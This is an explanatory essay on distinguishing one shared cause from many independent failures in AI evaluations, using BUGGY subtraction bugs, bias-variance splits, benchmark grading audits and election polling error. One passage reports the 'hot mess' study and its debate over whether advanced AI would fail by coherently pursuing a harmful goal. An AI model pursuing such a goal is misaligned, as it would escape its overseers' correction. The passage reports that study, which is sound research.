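# Telling one systematic error from many independent mistakes in AI evaluations

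## What it means for failures to share a cause

An AI evaluation scores a model's answers to a set of test items. It produces a failure rate and a list of failures, but neither shows how many separate faults caused them. One mistaken belief can produce forty wrong answers that look much like the result of forty unrelated slips. The two cases need different repairs and leave different risks. The problem of telling them apart is older than AI testing, and some of the clearest work on it comes from school arithmetic.

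A pupil answers 25 for 52 − 37, 77 for 91 − 28, and 52 for 64 − 12, of which only the last is correct. All three answers follow from one rule, which is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. In 52 − 37 that gives 5 − 3 = 2 and 7 − 2 = 5. In 64 − 12 the larger digit is on top in both columns, so the rule gives the correct answer. A teacher who only marks answers right or wrong sees two errors in three attempts and may suspect carelessness. Anyone who knows the rule can predict which problems the pupil will get right and the exact wrong answers to the others.

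### How BUGGY diagnosed pupils

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton turned this observation into a computer program called BUGGY, which they described in a 1978 paper. They borrowed the word "bug" from programming to mean a small fault in an otherwise sound procedure. An earlier report that led to it, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), divides subtraction into steps, such as comparing two digits or borrowing from the next column, and gives faulty versions of the steps alongside the correct ones. To diagnose a pupil, the program swaps in the faulty versions, singly and in combination, runs them on the pupil's problems and finds which ones reproduce the pupil's answers. The smaller-from-larger bug turns 15300 − 9522 into 14222 (the right answer is 5778). The same report lists about two dozen other answers to this problem, all produced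 by simple bugs.

The 1978 paper tested the idea on 1,325 pupils who took a 15-item subtraction test. According to Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, bugs accounted for more than 40 percent of the errors. More than 20 percent of the answer sheets matched a single bug on every item, and another 20 percent came close. Bugs did not explain a large share of the errors, possibly more than half, so the result does not justify assuming that every wrong answer has a rule behind it. The analysis also found that 107 pupils had a bug in borrowing from zero and had missed all six items that required it. This could not be seen from their scores of 60 percent alone, because six unrelated slips would have produced the same score.

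A rule that fits the answers can still be the wrong rule. Brown and colleagues turned BUGGY into a game in which teachers set problems for a simulated pupil and tried to identify its bug. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and guessed that the pupil added the carry digit to the units digit within the same column (7 + 5 = 12, and 1 + 2 = 3). The team tried two more problems, 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and declared the bug found. The team then had to predict the pupil's answer to 21 + 39. Its rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15, the sum of all four digits. The team had chosen tests so similar to the first example that both rules gave the same answers on all three problems.

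Sometimes one well-chosen problem is enough to tell two possible causes of an error apart. A pupil who writes 121 for 140 − 21 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger, or may believe that zero minus any number is that number. The problem 143 − 28 distinguishes the two, because only the first mistake gives 125. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) bases its diagnostic method on follow-up questions like this, but cautions that a rule that matches a pupil's answers does not by itself establish how the pupil reasoned.

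Correct answers can also help show whether failures share a cause. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, includes a task in which a pupil with the smaller-from-larger bug has answered eight subtraction items, two of them correctly. Trouble with zeros doesn't explain the errors, because three of the wrong items contain no zero. Carelessness doesn't explain them either, because the pupil is right on exactly the items that need no borrowing. An evaluator who read only the wrong answers would miss this evidence against carelessness.

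### The basic terms

A *failure* is one run of one test item that the grader (a program, a model or a person) scores as wrong or unacceptable. If a model attempts the same item ten times and gets it wrong four times, it has four failures on that item.

A *shared cause* is one thing whose removal would make a whole group of failures disappear. It may be a false belief, a bug in the surrounding software, or a training signal that rewarded the wrong behaviour. Safety engineers use a closely related concept, common cause failures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Analysts of nuclear plants model these failures separately because a backup pump doesn't help if the fault that stops the main pump also stops the backup.

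*Systematic error* is error that recurs in the same direction because of a shared cause, so averaging over more runs or more items does not remove it. The term comes from the science of measurement. The 2012 vocabulary of measurement terms from the OIML, an international body for legal metrology, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement, and random error as the component that varies unpredictably. The pupil's error varies predictably. It is 10 on the first problem, 14 on the second and zero on the third, but it never makes an answer too small, because the rule only turns negative differences in a column into positive ones. A longer worksheet would give a more precise estimate of the pupil's error rate but would not reduce the error.

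Mistakes are *independent* when knowing that one occurred doesn't help an evaluator predict whether another will. A pupil who misreads a 3 as an 8 on one problem and loses count on another has made independent, or nearly independent, mistakes. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, call such errors slips, meaning unintended actions, and contrast them with bugs, which seem to reflect mistaken beliefs about the skill. They attributed a bug to a pupil only if it generated the pupil's answers to an entire test, which makes a chance match very unlikely.

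A *shortcut* is a feature that a model relies on because it predicted the right answer in training, though it is not what makes the answer right. Pupils learn shortcuts too. If every practice problem has the larger digit on top, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets every answer right and has no reason to doubt the method. Some pupils borrow in every column, and Brown and VanLehn cite a similar conjecture that they learned to do this from a series of examples in which borrowing was always necessary.

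### Same topic, same mechanism, same fix

People who say that a group of failures has "the same cause" may mean that the failures concern the same topic, that the same mechanism produces them, or that the same fix would remove them. In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false.

A shared topic is the easiest similarity to see among failures and the weakest guide to whether they share a cause. Brown and colleagues describe a boy whose teacher thought his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column added up to more than nine, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. He did the same in multiplication, writing 4 for 8 × 6 = 48. On a word problem that called for 2975 + 1828, he set up the sum correctly but got 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. His failures in addition, multiplication and word problems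 came largely from one habit, though his multiplication had other bugs as well. Failures on the same topic can also have different mechanisms, as with the two dozen wrong answers to the single problem 15300 − 9522.

The same mechanism can also cause errors in problems that are worded completely differently. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026), a library of 101 documented wrong rules in executable form, describes a pupil who believes that √(a² + b²) equals a + b. The pupil evaluates √(x² + 25) at x = 8 and answers 13. When asked for the straight-line distance after a walk of 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north, the pupil answers 11, although the correct answer is about 8.5. Recognising the rule across such a change is hard. Nine language models were shown one worked mistake and asked for the same pupil's answer to a differently framed problem. Their accuracy was 40 percent, compared with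 66 percent when they solved problems directly.

Many of a language model's errors can share one cause. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight base models, which have learned only to continue text, on problems such as 3 − 8. Several were near perfect when the result was positive but scored below 5 percent when it was negative. In about 95 percent of OLMo-2-13B's failures on negative results, the model gave the right digits but left out the minus sign. The same mistake explains only about a third of Qwen3-8B's failures, so the two models had different mixtures of faults even though they failed on the same topic and had nearly the same score.

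When the correct answer was negative, Gemma-2-9B was right 1 percent of the time, or 25 percent if the sign is ignored. With five worked examples in the prompt, it got the digits right 96 percent of the time but never the full answer. The examples mostly fixed the digits but not the missing minus sign. If failures with the same cause should respond to the same fix, the model had at least two faults.

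By definition, failures share a cause if they disappear when someone changes one particular thing. This test is practical because evaluators can rarely observe a mechanism inside a model, and it is easy to invent a plausible one after the fact. They can check whether the failures disappear by counting them. Developers also need to know which change removes the failures before they start working on a repair.

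The test has a weakness, because a broad enough fix can remove errors that have different causes. A calculator would eliminate all of the pupil's arithmetic errors, whatever produced them. After further training to follow instructions, Jobanputra and colleagues' models scored between 88 and 100 percent on the negative results. For Gemma-2-9B, that training corrected both the digits and the sign, but it would be odd to conclude that the two faults had been one. A fix is evidence of a shared cause only if it changes the suspected cause and leaves most other things alone.

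### How finely to describe a cause

Even with narrow fixes, the number of causes depends on the level at which we describe them. Suppose a model gives the wrong deadline for a tax return in some answers and the wrong tax rate in others. Both errors come from the same outdated guide in its training data, which was included because the developer did not check the dates of web pages. There are two causes if we count false facts, but only one if we count documents. There is also one if we look at the training method, but it is broader, because the same failure to check dates let in other outdated pages and causes failures on other subjects.

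None of these counts is wrong. Brown and VanLehn used the same kind of layering, explaining errors by bugs and bugs by a further theory. On their account, a pupil who lacks some step of the procedure gets stuck, improvises, and so acquires a bug. Different improvisations at the same point produce different bugs, so a teacher could find several bugs in a class and trace them all to one missing lesson.

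It makes sense to count causes at the level where someone can act. A company that has licensed the model and cannot retrain it can put the correct deadline and the correct rate into the model's instructions, so it has two causes to fix. The developer can fix both at once by removing the guide. Filtering all training pages by date would catch more outdated pages, but it would cost more and could introduce new errors. A claim that forty failures have one cause is therefore incomplete without a description of the change that would remove them.

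### Why the count matters

Suppose a model fails 40 of 1,000 runs, a rate of 4 percent. If all 40 failures share one cause, a single fix may bring the rate close to zero, but if each has its own cause, 40 separate fixes may barely lower it.

Fixing forty separate causes would deal with every failure on the list, but probably not with most of the failures still to come. A cause that turned up once in 1,000 runs is probably rare, and when forty such causes turn up once each, there are likely to be many more that didn't turn up at all. Most failures in a fresh set of 1,000 runs would come from those. The calculation is part of estimating the risk that remains after the fixes. Most real lists will fall between the extremes, with one or two causes behind many of the failures and a separate cause behind each of the rest. The developer's first few fixes then bring most of the benefit.

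### The order of work

An evaluator starts by rerunning the failures and auditing the grading, because a grading error or a one-off slip can look like a lasting property of the model. The evaluator then tests whether the failures occur together more often than chance would produce. If they do, the evaluator looks for candidate causes by finding the kinds of input on which the model does badly and sorting the failures by what went wrong. Each candidate remains a guess until the evaluator changes the suspected cause and checks which failures disappear. A developer can then build a fix, which the evaluator tests on both old and new items. Finally, the evaluator estimates the remaining risk, including the risk from causes that no test has found.

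## First checks: rerunning the failures and auditing the grading

A list of failures from a single run usually mixes items the model always gets wrong with items it happened to get wrong that time. Rerunning the items separates the two. Auditing the grader and the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) can then find failures the model did not cause.

### Rerunning the failures

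Suppose a model fails 40 of 1,000 items in one run. It fails 20 of these every time. The other 20 come from a pool of 67 items that it fails in about three runs out of ten. A second run over all 1,000 items would again produce about 40 failures, but only about 26 would also be on the first list (the 20 stable ones and about 6 from the pool). If someone searched only the first list for a shared feature, 20 of the 40 items would be there by chance.

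Thirty reruns of each failed item are enough to separate the two groups. If an item fails 30 of 30 runs, its true failure rate is above 88 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If it fails 9 of 30, the rate is between 15 and 49 percent. The original run should not count towards either figure, because the evaluator chose the item for failing that run. Rerunning only the failures misses the 47 items in the pool that happened to pass the first time, so a sample of the passes is worth rerunning too.

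Current models still have many intermittent failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single run, and with several attempts they could solve every family. But on average, they answered every variant correctly in every run for only 85.8 percent of families.

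Whether a failure counts as stable depends on what changes between runs. If the evaluator turns off random sampling, a model gives nearly the same output each time, so 30 identical failures provide little more evidence than one. Changing an irrelevant detail of the question tests stability more strictly. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), twelve models answered 1,700 multiple-choice questions with the options in eight different orders. Each model gave the same wrong answer all eight times on between 12.1 and 27.0 percent of the questions. GPT-6.1-sol chose the same answer in every order on about 81 percent of the questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong.

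### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to divide error into a stable part and a part that varies:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of the individual answers around that average. In the traditional use, researchers retrain a model many times and compare the results. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead kept each model fixed and ran it repeatedly on the same question. They defined *error-incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance, adding up both quantities over all questions before dividing:

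error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

If a fraction f of the runs on a pass/fail item fail, the error is f, the squared bias is f² and the variance is f(1 − f). The item that fails 30 of 30 runs has an error of 1, all of it from bias. The item that fails 9 of 30 has an error of 0.3, made up of 0.09 squared bias and 0.21 variance, so its error-incoherence (variance divided by error) is 0.7. For a single pass/fail item, error-incoherence therefore equals the pass rate and provides no extra information.

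Across all 1,000 items, the total error is about 40 and the total variance about 14, a ratio of 0.35. Half of the listed failures were unstable, but only about a third of the error is variance, because an item that fails three times in ten is also slightly wrong on average. The ratio is not the percentage of failures that would go away on a rerun.

The split is more informative when the evaluator records which answer the model gave in each run. Suppose a model gets a four-option question wrong in all 30 runs. If it picks the same wrong option every time, all of the error is bias. If it spreads its answers evenly over the three wrong options, a third of the error, as measured by squared differences (the Brier score), is variance. Pass/fail scoring gives the same result for a model with a definite false belief and one that is guessing among wrong answers. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele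 and colleagues mainly used a version of the split based on the logarithms of probabilities, and found that the squared version gave qualitatively similar results.

The split between bias and variance also predicts which errors repetition can reduce. Hägele and colleagues sampled 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. A majority vote can do better on some items. With nine votes, an item that fails 30 percent of the time fails about 10 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help with an item that fails every time, and it increases errors when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

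### What the "hot mess" study found

The study's larger aim was to find out whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" with no consistent goal. The models, all current in summer 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), fixed software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, and answered safety questions, such as ones about being disconnected. Each question had at least 30 samples. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three samples per set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples.

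Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though it does not prove that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may be able to make only one answer plausible, while a long argument can make several plausible. Longer attempts at those questions would then produce more varied answers with any model.

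The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions and less consistent on the hardest questions, although the researchers called the second trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure, and the larger models reduced bias faster than variance.

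RobertM, a commenter on AI safety, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments, including four of the five groups of questions for the Gemma 3 models, where error-incoherence fell. RobertM also objected to the word "incoherence", because a model with a tiny error rate would count as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, but could still pursue a harmful goal very capably. On this view, the experiments do not support conclusions about how superintelligent systems would fail.

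One of the researchers accepted part of this and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, revised the accompanying blog post and apologised for its sloppy parts, but defended the paper. Sohl-Dickstein called the relationship with model size "complex" and the one with task length "extremely robust". Sohl-Dickstein also argued that a model whose errors are mostly variance would be safer, because any bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across copies or over time.

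The finding on length is better supported than the one on size, at least as a correlation. An evaluator with a list of failures needs to know only how much of the error on these items would recur, so the dispute about superintelligence matters less to them. To judge this, they have to read the ratio alongside the error rate, since the ratio can rise simply because a model has stopped making stable errors.

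### Stable failures can have separate causes

Whether a failure recurs on reruns is a separate question from whether it shares a cause with other failures. Among both stable and unstable failures, some come from one systematic fault and others are isolated mistakes.

| | Cause shared with other items | Cause confined to one item |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable: fails in every run** | The model leaves the minus sign off every negative answer | The model has the wrong date for one treaty |
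| **Unstable: fails in some runs** | A search tool times out on a third of its calls | The model sometimes loses count in one long calculation |

Forty failures that recur on every rerun may still be forty separate factual errors. Failures that come and go may also share a single bug, as happened at Anthropic in 2025, when the step that selects likely next words had an intermittent fault.

Error-incoherence does not distinguish the two columns, because it is calculated separately for each item and then summed. If a tool is down during nine of 30 runs and ten items need it, all ten fail in the same nine runs. If ten unrelated items each fail in a different set of nine runs, error-incoherence is still 0.7. The two cases differ in which failures coincide, so the evaluator should keep the full record of every item in every run, not only the failure rates.

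Reruns also cannot show whether the model or the grader is at fault. Hägele and colleagues assumed for simplicity that none of their questions had wrong labels. If the answer key is wrong and the model is consistently right, the model appears to fail 30 times out of 30, and the formula counts all of that apparent error as bias.

### How CORE-Bench Hard lost 24 of its 26 failures

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers. The agent gets a paper's code and must install what it needs, run it, and answer questions about the output. A team at Princeton reports the scores on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent with the team's own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and it scored 78 percent. After the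 team corrected errors in the grading, the score was about 95 percent.

The exact percentages on the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, correspond to the following counts.

| Setup | Tasks passed | Failures | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 26 | – |
| Claude Code | 35 of 45 (77.8%) | 10 | 16 |
| Claude Code, grading corrected | 42 of 44 (95.5%) | 2 | 8 |

The model stayed the same, but 24 of the 26 failures disappeared. An evaluator who had treated the original list as evidence about Opus 4.5 would have looked for the causes inside the model, when most of the failures depended on something else.

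Changing the scaffold removed a net 16 failures. Claude Code may have solved more than 16 of the tasks that CORE-Agent failed, while failing a few that CORE-Agent passed. Each score also comes from a single run. DeepSeek R1, another model on the leaderboard, was run twice with each of two scaffolds, and its two results with each scaffold differed by two tasks. Random variation could therefore account for a few of the 16, but hardly for all of them.

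These 16 failures may have had more than one cause, because a new scaffold changes the instructions, the tools and the stopping rules all at once. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 20 tasks to 28 and Sonnet 4 from 15 to 21, but lowered Opus 4.1 from 23 to 19. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Testing these explanations would require changing one part of the scaffold at a time.

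The causes of the grading errors are clearer. When building the benchmark, the team ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results, to allow for rounding and random variation. For some papers all three runs gave exactly the same number, so the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only in the last decimal places. This one rule caused failures on unrelated papers. Other tasks had ambiguous wording, and the grader accepted only one of the valid interpretations. One task had become impossible because the dataset it needed was no longer online.

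The team writes that it regraded eight tasks as correct and removed the impossible one. If all nine had been among the original ten failures, only one failure would remain, but the team reports two genuine failures, which agrees with the leaderboard's 95.5 percent. The published counts are therefore slightly inconsistent, and eight is the safer figure for the number of failures the corrections removed.

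No one noticed these errors while agents were weak. When the team built the benchmark, the best score was around 20 percent, or about 36 failures, so the eight faulty tasks could have accounted for at most 22 percent of them. An agent that could not run the code would have failed those tasks under any grading. For Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, grading problems accounted for eight of the ten failures. As models improve, genuine failures disappear but faulty tasks remain, so a new model's results may need an audit even if an older model's did not.

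### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

OpenAI followed this order, rerunning and then auditing, with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. A model passes a task if its code passes tests that the model cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4 percent).

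In 49 of the 82, the tests depended on a detail that a correct solution didn't need. One task required a program that draws diagrams of code to show type information. Its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution failed if it used any other name. In 26 more tasks, the tests checked for things the description didn't call for. One set of tests covered three bugs although the description mentioned only one. The remaining seven had other problems.

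The figure of 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 had trouble with. Even if all the other tasks are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. Hägele and colleagues ran their models on the same 500 tasks, so the tests probably caused part of the error they measured. A correct solution that the tests always rejected would have counted as bias, and one that passed only when the model guessed the function's name would have added to the variance.

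Passes need auditing too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the task description left out. The model knew about the parameter from the software's release notes, and its written reasoning referred to them. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

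Later in 2026 the company withdrew that recommendation too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the tests then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, and this review identified 249 as broken. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little, so that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents. Because these faults let wrong solutions pass, they can't be found by reviewing only the failures.

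### Finding wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys are also common in expert-written tests. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by professional mathematicians. A June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

Checking every answer key by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors can start with questions on which many models agree with each other and disagree with the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this for 5,406 MMLU questions with twelve models from three companies. As reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all twelve chose the same answer against the key on 69 questions. Reviewers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer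 was right in 61. But the method missed many wrong keys. An earlier expert review had corrected 85 keys in the same 5,406 questions, and the models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the answer key is wrong when there are fewer models, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) covers three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64 to 74 percent of cases, compared with 26 to 27 percent when their answers came from randomly matched questions. Some of that agreement may come from errors in the key, since an answer counts as wrong when it differs from the key. The study therefore treats the 134 questions on which the models unanimously disagreed with the key only as candidates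 for review.

An audit is more convincing if the auditor doesn't know which items the models failed. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, the auditor judged three groups of questions, shuffled together, without seeing the tested models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published answer key, re-examined every objection and upheld objections to 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the leading models disagreed, and none of 60 that every model had answered correctly. The last group shows that the auditor did not simply object to everything. However, the auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, a model that may share some mistakes with those tested, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions.

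Removing all 125 flagged questions raised each model's score by only two or three percentage points and left the ranking of the twelve models almost unchanged. Someone who only wanted to know which model was best could have ignored the faulty answer keys, but not someone studying the questions that every model missed, since about 61 percent of those were suspect.

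## How pollsters separate shared error from scatter

The failures that remain after the reruns and the audit are real, but they may have one shared cause or forty separate ones. Election pollsters have long faced a similar problem, with better data for solving it, because many firms poll the same election and the official count later shows how far off each of them was. If the polls all miss in the same direction, they share an error, but if they miss in both directions, most of the error is scatter, such as the luck of who answered the phone.

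### Why averaging more polls stops helping

Suppose n polls of one election all have the same shared error b, and each also has independent scatter with a standard deviation of σ. The mean squared error of their average is

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

This is the split into bias and variance again, with polls in place of runs. If the shared error is 2 points and the scatter is 3, a single poll is typically off by 3.6 points (the square root of 4 + 9). The average of ten polls is typically off by 2.2 points, and the average of 100 by 2.0. A forecaster who assumed the polls had no shared error would expect the average of 100 to be off by 0.3 points.

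Pollsters can't find the shared error b from the polls alone; they need the election result. Adding 2 points to every poll doesn't change the differences between them, so close agreement shows only that the scatter is small.

### Measuring the shared error

Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. For each poll, they subtracted the Republican's share of the two-party vote from the Republican's share of two-party support in the poll.

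The typical error (the root mean square) was 3.5 points, about twice what most reported margins of error imply. Those margins usually reflect only chance variation in who is sampled. If that were the only source of error, 95 percent intervals would contain the election result for 95 percent of polls. They contained it for 73 percent of Senate polls, 74 percent of polls for governor and 88 percent of presidential polls.

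Large errors could just mean that polls have more scatter than pollsters report. Across all the elections, the errors centred on roughly zero, so the polls had no lasting tilt towards either party. But they could still have leaned Republican in one election and Democratic in the next.

To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers averaged the polls in each election and looked at how far each average missed the result. They then simulated unbiased polls with the same numbers of respondents, and the simulated averages landed much closer to the results than the real ones. Even when they halved the number of respondents in each simulated poll, which doubles its variance, the real averages still missed by visibly more, especially in races for senator and governor.

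A rough calculation shows why the extra variance was not enough to explain the errors in the polling averages. The data contain about seven polls per election, each with a scatter of about 2 points from random sampling. Averaging seven polls reduces that to 0.8 points, or 1.1 if the variance doubles. If independent scatter were large enough to put the averages regularly 2 points off, the individual polls would disagree with each other much more than they do.

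The researchers then estimated both parts with a statistical model. For a poll with m respondents, taken t days before an election in which the Republican won a share v of the vote, the model is

poll result ~ Normal(p, s²)

logit(p) = logit(v) + α + βt

s² = p(1 − p)/m + τ²

Here p is the result the poll would give on average and s is its scatter. The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), keeps the shares between 0 and 1. α and β describe the error common to all polls of that election, and β lets that error change steadily over time. The scatter has a part due to random sampling, p(1 − p)/m, and an extra part, τ², for everything else that differs between polls. Each election has its own α, β and τ, but the model draws these from common distributions, which makes the estimates more stable for elections with few polls.

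Regardless of direction, the shared error averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governors' races and 1.2 in presidential races. When the researchers fitted the model to simulated polls with no shared error, it estimated an average of 0.2 points, so the method itself accounts for little of the result.

The split depends partly on how the analyst sets up the model. Some firms' polls consistently favour one party more than other firms' polls do, and this model counts those differences as scatter. An analyst who modelled each firm separately would find more bias and less variance in the same polls.

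Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share some error because firms tend to miss the same hard-to-reach people, use similar rules to guess who will vote, and make similar corrections for people who don't respond. Errors were also correlated across races. When a state's polls for governor erred in one direction, its Senate polls tended to err in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlations for the other two pairs of offices were 0.39 and 0.50.

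### The choice of polling days

A poll measures opinion on the day it is taken, and voters can change their minds before the election. Any change that the model does not describe correctly counts as polling error. In *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, Tierney and Volfovsky (2024) refitted the model with cut-offs ranging from the last day of the campaign to the last 100 days. In 67 of 221 presidential contests (30 percent), the choice of cut-off changed which candidate the polls appeared to have overestimated.

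In Pennsylvania in 2008, for example, many early polls showed strong Republican support that later faded. Fitting them made the model's line steeper, so it ended lower on election day. Adding polls that were good for the Republican therefore made it look, in the model, as if polls had overestimated the Democrat.

Tierney and Volfovsky replaced the straight line with a random walk, in which opinion can move up or down a little each day. Early polls then count for less if opinion was volatile. Switching models changed the apparent direction of the error in 17 percent of contests. The older model's estimates of shared error were about 10 percent more extreme than theirs in presidential races and 25 percent more extreme in Senate races.

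This objection weakens estimates for individual elections more than the general finding. A 100-day window is also much longer than the original study's three weeks. However, the older model was usually less stable than the new one even with cut-offs between 14 and 28 days. The new model still found that polls overstated Democratic support by about 2 points in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

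### What shared error does to joint outcomes

Shared error matters even more when a forecast depends on several results at once. Suppose a candidate leads in three states but has a 20 percent chance of losing each one. If the polling errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If one error affects all three equally, the candidate loses either all of them or none, so the chance of losing all three is 20 percent. The table also gives a case in between, assuming normally distributed errors.

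| Polling errors in the three states | Chance of losing all three | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 49% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5% | 39% |
| Identical | 20% | 20% |

The expected number of upsets is 0.6 in every row. Correlation makes it more likely that everything goes wrong and more likely that nothing does. An evaluator who knows only the average failure rate can't tell which row applies.

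In 2024, forecasters gave Kamala Harris and Donald Trump nearly equal chances, and the polls were close in all seven battleground states. Before the election, the forecaster Nate Silver pointed out that an ordinary polling error of about 3 points could still give one candidate all seven (quoted in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, 2025), and Trump went on to win them all.

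Ignoring shared error distorts the most confident forecasts the most. Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* (2016) describes a hypothetical state where Hillary Clinton leads by 3.5 points. One model gives her a 70 percent chance of winning and another gives her 99 percent. If all the polls overstate her lead by 4 points, the corrected chances are 47 percent in the first model and 37 percent in the second. The second model was more confident only because it allowed for an error of about 1.5 points in her lead, compared with nearly 7 in the first.

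Different kinds of evidence can also share an error. On election night in 2016, Andrew Gelman, a co-author of the 2018 study, updated a forecast using polls and early-voting tallies, both of which pointed to Clinton. He wrote in *Election forecasting updating error* (2016) that ignoring the correlations in the early tallies had produced "a false feeling of near-certainty".

### Covariance matrices and absurd scenarios

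Forecasters record their assumptions about shared error in a covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each state. The diagonal entries are the variances of the states' polling errors, and each off-diagonal entry is the correlation between two states' errors multiplied by both standard deviations. With three states, standard deviations of 3 points and correlations of 0.5, the diagonal entries are 9 and the rest are 4.5. The average error then has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with 1.7 if the errors were independent. Forecasters use the matrix to simulate thousands of sets of errors, add each set to the polls and count how often each combination of state results occurs.

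There are too few elections to estimate every correlation between states directly, so forecasters have to use judgement. For The Economist's forecast, described in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) started with a matrix of correlations between states in past results and in characteristics such as education. They set the negative correlations to zero and added a constant to every entry, so that all states would tend to move together. They then used a scaled version of the matrix to model the polling errors. They warned that the forecast was sensitive to these choices.

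A bad choice about how much error states share may not show in the headline forecast but may be obvious in the combinations of state results. In *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020), Gelman discussed several odd combinations he found in a rival forecast by the website FiveThirtyEight. In one simulated outcome, Joe Biden won every state except New Jersey, which is safely Democratic. Trump won the election in only 60 percent of the simulations in which he won California, although a Republican who could win California should win almost everywhere. Gelman conjectured that FiveThirtyEight had added large independent errors for each state. A huge error confined to California could then give Trump that state without helping him elsewhere.

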